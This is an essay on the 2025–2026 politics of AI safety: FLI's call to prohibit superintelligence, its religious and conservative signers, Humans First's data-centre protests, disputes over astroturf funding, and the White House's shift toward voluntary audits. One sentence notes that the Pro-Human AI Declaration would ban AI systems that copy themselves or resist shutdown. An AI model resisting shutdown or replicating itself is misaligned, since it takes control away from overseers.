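On October 22, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Both conditions must hold, so a system that scientists judged safe would remain forbidden if the public did not want it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

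Hardin's announcement for FLI, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named three religious leaders among the signers. Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, are evangelical Protestants. The third, Paolo Benanti, is a Catholic priest who advises the pope on AI. They signed as individuals, without committing the denominations in Kim's association or the Vatican. Moore's organisation later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in its own name.

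Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. Bannon is a Catholic and Beck a Latter-day Saint, but neither holds a religious office, and FLI listed them as "leading media voices". Counting them as faith leaders would overstate the religious support. Other signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

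The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s call to prohibit superintelligence opened with hundreds of signers, and FLI reported more than 15,000 by that evening. The total reached almost 65,000 by the end of the month, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By June 2026, FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015. Anyone could sign online, so these totals don't measure opinion in the churches.

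FLI published a poll of Americans with the statement. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, another 34% wanted to wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% favoured unregulated development. The article disclosed that FLI funds Transformer's publisher. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, summarised the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, because a person can want some regulation and still want to race. The combined 64% who wanted to wait or never develop it is the better measure of support for the statement.

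### Whether Moore's two positions fit together

Of the three religious leaders FLI named, only Moore had also signed the May letter. He seems to have considered the two positions consistent. In his comment for FLI's announcement, he repeated the letter's sentence about useful tools and uncontrollable machines almost word for word, then added that creating superintelligent machines was unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

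The two documents are consistent if tools and superintelligence are separate products. A program that designs drugs need not outperform people at anything else, and a country could lead the world in such programs while forbidding a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. But AI companies build many of their tools on general models, and they improve the tools by making those models more capable. One signatory, commenting on Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, also argued that a machine that merely equalled humans would become superintelligent once its owner added hardware or ran more copies. Any effective prohibition would therefore need to limit general models, and that limit would start to slow the tools as companies approached it.

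Winning the AI race is harder to reconcile with a prohibition. The May signers did not say what winning meant. If it means having the best medicine, industry and defence, most of the race could continue under a prohibition. But Perrigo reported that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first, and several leading companies say that superintelligence is their goal. The United States could not win that race while prohibiting its own companies from building superintelligence.

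Moore could answer, as Tristan Harris has said of the United States and China, that nobody wins by building a machine nobody can control. Harris, a technology critic who signed the October statement, added that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of both countries' nuclear command systems. This answer works if both governments believe in the danger. If China thinks it can control the machine, an American prohibition would give it the lead. Moore's position therefore needs an agreement with China, and neither document asks for one.

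Another difference is that the May letter objected only to machines beyond anyone's control, whereas the October statement would forbid even a controllable superintelligence until the public accepted it. Moore can hold both as principles, but he can keep his promise that AI need not slow down only while superintelligence is far off. Once it is near, he would be supporting something close to the kind of halt he had deplored in nuclear power.

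### The Rome statement

Moore and Kim were in Rome when FLI released its statement. About forty religious leaders, scholars and technologists had met there for two days at the invitation of the American Security Foundation, and on October 22 they signed a joint statement on AI ethics. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) listed Benanti among the participants, along with Gerrit Gong, one of the twelve apostles of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The signers included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish media project 18Forty. Two Catholic conservatives, Ryan Anderson and Carter Snead, also signed, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025).

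The signers believed that God made people in his image and that this created a duty to keep AI "under human control". Their five principles were accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. Most of these principles apply to products already on sale. The signers wanted independent testing, protection for children, and care to ensure that AI never replaced human relationships or moral responsibility.

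They also drew a "moral red line". Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes them as saying that nobody should build superintelligence before people agree that it is safe, that humans can control it and that "the broader public" wants it. These are nearly FLI's two conditions, and their definition of superintelligence closely matches the one in FLI's announcement, which suggests that the drafters knew FLI's text or had help from people who did. But the Rome signers asked for agreement among people in general where FLI asked for scientific consensus, and they did not say that governments should enforce the line.

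Their practical plans had little to do with superintelligence. Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities were to build a test of how accurately AI systems describe religious faith. Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, expected many systems to get an F at first, and hoped believers would use their power as consumers to make the companies improve. Kim later wrote that the Rome meeting had established a "moral vocabulary", and that the group met again in Athens in late May 2026. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026) describes regulation as "a guardrail, not a brake". That description fits the five principles well, but it does not fit a prohibition on superintelligence, which would stop development, even if only temporarily.

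### What FLI and the religious leaders gained

FLI gained allies whom Trump's supporters already trusted. In a March 2023 open letter, FLI had asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and critics still used that letter to dismiss anyone who worried about AI. An evangelical minister who had backed Trump early was much harder to dismiss as a hostile outsider. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the October signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and mentioned religious leaders among them.

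The ministers gained attention and expertise. FLI gave the May letter a website, and Perrigo reported that FLI representatives passed the text to journalists. In October, Moore and Kim signed the call to prohibit superintelligence alongside Nobel laureates and the field's most cited scientists. Deaton said in Rome that religious leaders needed to know enough about AI not to feel "outgunned", and his foundation planned a workshop for them.

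The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for similar courses, short videos and discussion guides, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced on October 30. The first users would be evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. A website would also point believers to official consultations where they could comment on AI policy. FLI also employs a U.S. faith liaison, Brian Boyd, who studied theology at Notre Dame and Oxford, according to its staff page *Brian J. A. Boyd*.

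This help exposed the ministers to the suspicion that outsiders had manufactured the support, a charge that opponents of the wider movement pressed in 2026. The May letter is good evidence against the simplest version of that charge, because an organisation that had called for a pause in 2023 would hardly have chosen on its own to tell Trump that AI must not slow down. The partners seem to have negotiated a short list of shared aims, and the ministers kept their own view of the AI race.

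### One sentence, many readings

Ball thought the October statement was popular because it did not say how a prohibition would work. Mowshowitz reported his argument that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Ball argued that if only some countries obeyed, another would build superintelligence anyway. Making every country obey would require an enforcer, and he feared a global body that nobody could check. Thiel's warning about world government is similar, although Thiel also invokes the Antichrist. The objection is awkward for nationalists such as Bannon, who distrust global institutions. Ball also asked how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe if the prohibition stopped their research. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

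Tegmark replied for the organisers that people can rightly demand a rule before they know how to write it. He said campaigners against child labour did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to enforce. Ball has the stronger argument on enforcement, because an inspector can find a child in a factory more easily than a dangerous capability in a model that has not finished training. Tegmark's point still holds for the statement's purpose as FLI described it, which was to show people how many others opposed a rush to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, added that critics who think superintelligence is many years away should expect to give up almost nothing for now under the prohibition, though this argument weakens as the technology gets closer.

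The signers' comments support Ball's suspicion that they had not agreed on what they wanted. In the announcement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark said experts "want to ban it". The two evangelicals also differed. Kim objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which good rules could address. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral, and if he meant that literally, neither scientific consensus nor a favourable poll would make it acceptable.

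## Organising on the right and the White House response, 2026

In January 2026 FLI sought agreement on details from the kind of coalition that had signed its one-sentence statement. It invited about 90 political, religious and civic leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), reprinted from The Verge, church leaders sat beside union representatives, and Trump supporters were in the same room as people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

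### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI published the result on March 4 as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The coalition had written it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin (2026) in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. FLI wrote the preamble itself. FLI also posted the guest list with a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The guests included Joe Allen of *War Room*, two people from the Heritage Foundation, and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO union federation and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

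The declaration has 33 principles. One repeats the October call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, but others are more concrete. The signers want companies to test a chatbot before release, as drug makers test drugs, for signs that it makes users suicidal. They want developers to be liable for defects, and executives to face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. They would ban AI systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and deny AI legal personhood. These proposals partly answer the complaint that the October statement had no content, but the signers still did not specify which body could ban a system or how it would recognise a dangerous one.

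The religious supporters included Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. On the right, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies signed. Labour support came from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Ralph Nader and Progressive Democrats of America joined from the left. The text gives no religious reason for any of its demands. It treats faith, family and community as things AI might damage, which let both believers and unbelievers sign it.

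The AFL-CIO's technology institute was more guarded. In a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, it supported the "spirit" of the principles and added its own list, which began with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining, measures few Republicans in Congress would vote for. Michael Toscano, a conservative at the Institute for Family Studies, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government, then under a Republican administration, of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

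### Humans First changes sides

CAIS was meanwhile building an organisation to recruit ordinary people. Allen told Transformer that he began discussing it in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS. Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026 and launched it in March as a nonpartisan movement with separate left and right coalitions. Allen represented the right at a meeting that month in a New York church hall. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through his work in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump.

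Amy Kremer led the coalition on the right. She had organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser recommended her to CAIS because she was good at gathering large numbers of ordinary people and had, in his words, "media savvy".

Humans First stayed nonpartisan for about a month. In April it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for "an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said of the earlier arrangement, "In theory, it was a great idea," but added that left and right turned out to work in completely different ways. In Transformer's assessment, accusations from the industry's allies also played a significant part, since Trump distrusts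 groups that are friendly with Democrats. Allen left over the split, conceding that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream".

The group lost its most religious voice when he left. Kremer gives other reasons for joining. She told the Examiner about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults kill themselves, and the Miami Herald reported that the "monster of social media" had also moved her to act.

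Under Kremer the group turned to data centres, where companies train and run AI. It called a national day of protest in July, with demonstrations planned in more than a dozen cities. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than thirty people marched through rain and wildfire smoke against a site planned by CoreWeave. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, first learned of Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist that day. In September Kremer, who sits on the Republican National Committee for Georgia, led a bus tour called the "AI Data Center Revolt" through states with important midterm races. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to make things harder for Republican candidates caught between Trump's support for data centres and their voters' dislike of them.

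Data centres are a good target for organisers because people can see them and a local council can refuse permission. But many opponents object to the noise, the water use or the electricity bill, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. A company that loses in one county can also build in another.

### The charge of fake grassroots

Supporters of the industry call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign that hides wealthy backers behind apparently ordinary members. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks had argued more broadly in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning and whose donors fund much AI safety work. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel called Humans First "a censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left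 had built and disguised.

Some of the links are real. Two CAIS employees set up Humans First, and CAIS lent it money to start. Kremer told Transformer in the summer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. Between November 2022 and early 2024, CAIS received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other donors.

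Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Examiner. "I don't know who he is." Her denial may well be accurate about direct gifts, but it does not address the loan, and early 2024 was only a little over two years before she spoke. Still, the loan does not show that CAIS controls her. CAIS does technical and policy research, and a Tea Party-style bus tour against data centres looks much more like Kremer's idea than CAIS's.

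The accusers have interests of their own. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that promised to spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. Sacks welcomed the group's launch, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Both backers stand to lose money if Kremer gets the rules she wants.

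Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, has less obvious ties to the industry. He found that Humans First used Action Network, an organising platform that markets itself to progressives. Berrien, in the Daily Wire article *Fake MAGA?*, took this as a sign that the group's conservative branding was false, but its use of the platform could equally be left over from the weeks when it had a left-wing half. Berrien also treated the word "nonpartisan" as a retreat from "America First", although Humans First had changed its description from "nonpartisan" to "America First".

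Schachtel allowed that Bannon and Beck might hold their views sincerely, and accused the organisers of having "harvested" them. The evidence supports "harvested" better than "fake". Donors and professionals from AI safety created the organisation, but Kenilworth residents were already angry about the data centre and fighting it at council meetings, and they used Humans First to draw more people.

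### The May letter and the postponed order

On Friday, May 15, Humans First sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his supporters, and Axios' *Scoop* made it public the following Monday. The signers wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before release. They compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. They warned that these AI systems could soon help people design bioweapons or break into infrastructure. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

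About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. That is roughly half of the list. Yet the arguments that news outlets quoted were based on national security and distrust of elites. The signers also included people who work in AI policy, such as Steinhauser, Toscano and Jason Van Beek of FLI, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

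Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the same Friday, the 135th anniversary of an earlier pope's letter on industrial labour. The encyclical therefore did not prompt the Humans First letter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, speakers stressed the pope's teaching that people's worth does not depend on what they can produce. American conservatives worried about job losses could use that argument, which has more authority among Catholics than Bannon's statements do. But Kremer's case rests on child safety and hostility to large technology companies, so it does not require the pope's support.

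The White House was already working on a much weaker measure. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an unprecedented ability to find ways into computer systems, and officials had spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the plan. On May 21, with executives already travelling to Washington for the signing, Trump postponed it indefinitely. He told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of" the American lead over China.

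Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, had telephoned Trump to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks feared voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. His second fear was reasonable, since Bannon and Kremer had asked for a compulsory system that week. But as a result, even a scheme that two leading companies accepted was unacceptable to Trump in May.

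### From "hoax" to outside auditors

Over the summer some of the most effective warnings came from inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. In September an employee named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying the company was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman and Musk supported the idea.

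Trump's first reaction was hostile. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and called AI risk a "HOAX". Nicastro complained in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (The American Conservative, 2026) that the White House and its allies were using effective altruism as a "boogeyman" to explain away every doubt about unconstrained AI.

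The next day Bannon and Sanders appeared on the same stage in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event that FLI organised to press Congress to act, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Both attacked the power of technology companies, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

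These remedies would be hard to combine, because a treaty would require each government to have some way to check what the other was doing, and a quarantine would cut the contacts that make checking easier. Bannon had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but while his plan might slow China by denying it chips, it gives Beijing no reason to stop. Sanders's plan addresses that problem but depends on China keeping its word. Sanders also promised a bill with the Democratic congressman Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligence.

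Two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump changed course in practice. On September 29 he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord's title is not an endorsement of the campaigners' case about machines that outperform humans. On October 4 Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

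Trump still opposed strict regulation of AI. Bloomberg reported in November that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The accord is much closer to the voluntary order he had postponed in May than to the compulsory approval that Bannon and Kremer requested.

It is hard to credit the populists with the change. Axios predicted in May that their demands would become harder for the White House to ignore. But in August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". The source had an obvious motive to belittle a group that was embarrassing the president. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, replied that its leaders had supported Trump from the beginning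 and that he would come to understand what his base wanted.

Other causes have better support. Kahn traced the May order to Mythos. Transformer reported signs that the accelerationists' influence was waning after Sacks moved to an advisory role and Sriram Krishnan left. Musk lobbied against voluntary testing in May but supported a slowdown in September, so Trump faced less resistance from his own donors. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since Trump said after meeting Xi in May that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". The populists could still have made a deal with the industry's critics look less like a concession to Democrats, but that is a guess about Trump's reasoning.

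### Preemption and the Republican states

The president's December 2025 order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley objected. In May the administration was still urging Congress to replace what it called a "patchwork of conflicting state laws", so those laws remained in force.

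Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a version of preemption that critics of the industry might accept. Her Trump America AI Act, which she said Trump had asked her to introduce, would set one federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Tim Estes, founder of a company that makes AI tools for children, thought every part of Trump's coalition except the technology donors could support it. Preemption with strong federal protections would address Blackburn's July 2025 objection but disappoint those who want the states to keep experimenting.

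Efforts to regulate AI in Republican states have had mixed results. Texas has enacted one law to protect minors from online content that glorifies suicide and another against AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. Spitfire News reported that Allen and Kremer went to the Florida capitol to support DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which passed the state senate and then stalled. Republicans control both chambers of the legislature, and the bill stalled there without a federal law blocking it. In March, DeSantis instead directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

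Allen wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of the companies but doubts that politics will decide the matter. He told Mitchell that much depends on what the public embraces or refuses.

### What voters think, and what they vote on

In polls, Republican voters are much closer to the critics than to Sacks. In a 2025 Pew Research poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Kremer often cites a more recent poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. In a poll of Republican voters that FLI released the day after Trump postponed the May order, 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

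The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for these policies, surveyed 1,004 likely voters of all parties on February 19 and 20 for its *New Poll* (2026). Asked to choose between opposing statements, 80% chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. As FLI summarises them, neither statement mentions a drawback, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Some of the 80% would probably have answered differently if one had. The poll also found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. That is close to the 64% in FLI's October poll who wanted to wait or never build it, so this finding is at least stable.

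The evidence about religious voters is weaker. Kahn wrote that many religious Christians regard AI as a "false god", but he gave no figure. Three dozen pastors signed a letter, which shows that some clergy are willing to oppose the industry in public but is little evidence of what their congregations believe. Estes estimated that the parts of Trump's coalition opposed to the accelerationists make up more than 80% of the base, but he counted everyone who cares about families, factory jobs or China, many of whom may never have thought about AI policy.

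Republicans who tell pollsters that the government should test AI models may still choose candidates based on prices, immigration or loyalty to Trump. Bannon argued in January that fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason for Trump's falling support among young adults. Trump's approval rating in that group had dropped by 42 points in a year, but the drop could have many causes, and Bannon offered no evidence that isolated the effect of AI.

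Politicians and donors acted as if the issue might matter in November. Andreessen's firm had backed Leading the Future with the aim of raising or spending $100 million to oppose strict safeguards. On the other side, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, and it had a separate fund for Republican candidates (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Innovation Council Action planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

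That spending makes the midterm results a poor test of the populists' claim to speak for the base. Money from both sides could change the result of a race even if voters did not care about AI, especially if the advertisements were about something else. A candidate who defended a data centre might have lost because of electricity prices or Trump's unpopularity. To show that views on AI decided votes, a researcher would need to ask people in those districts what had changed their minds, or compare similar districts where only some candidates had taken up the issue.
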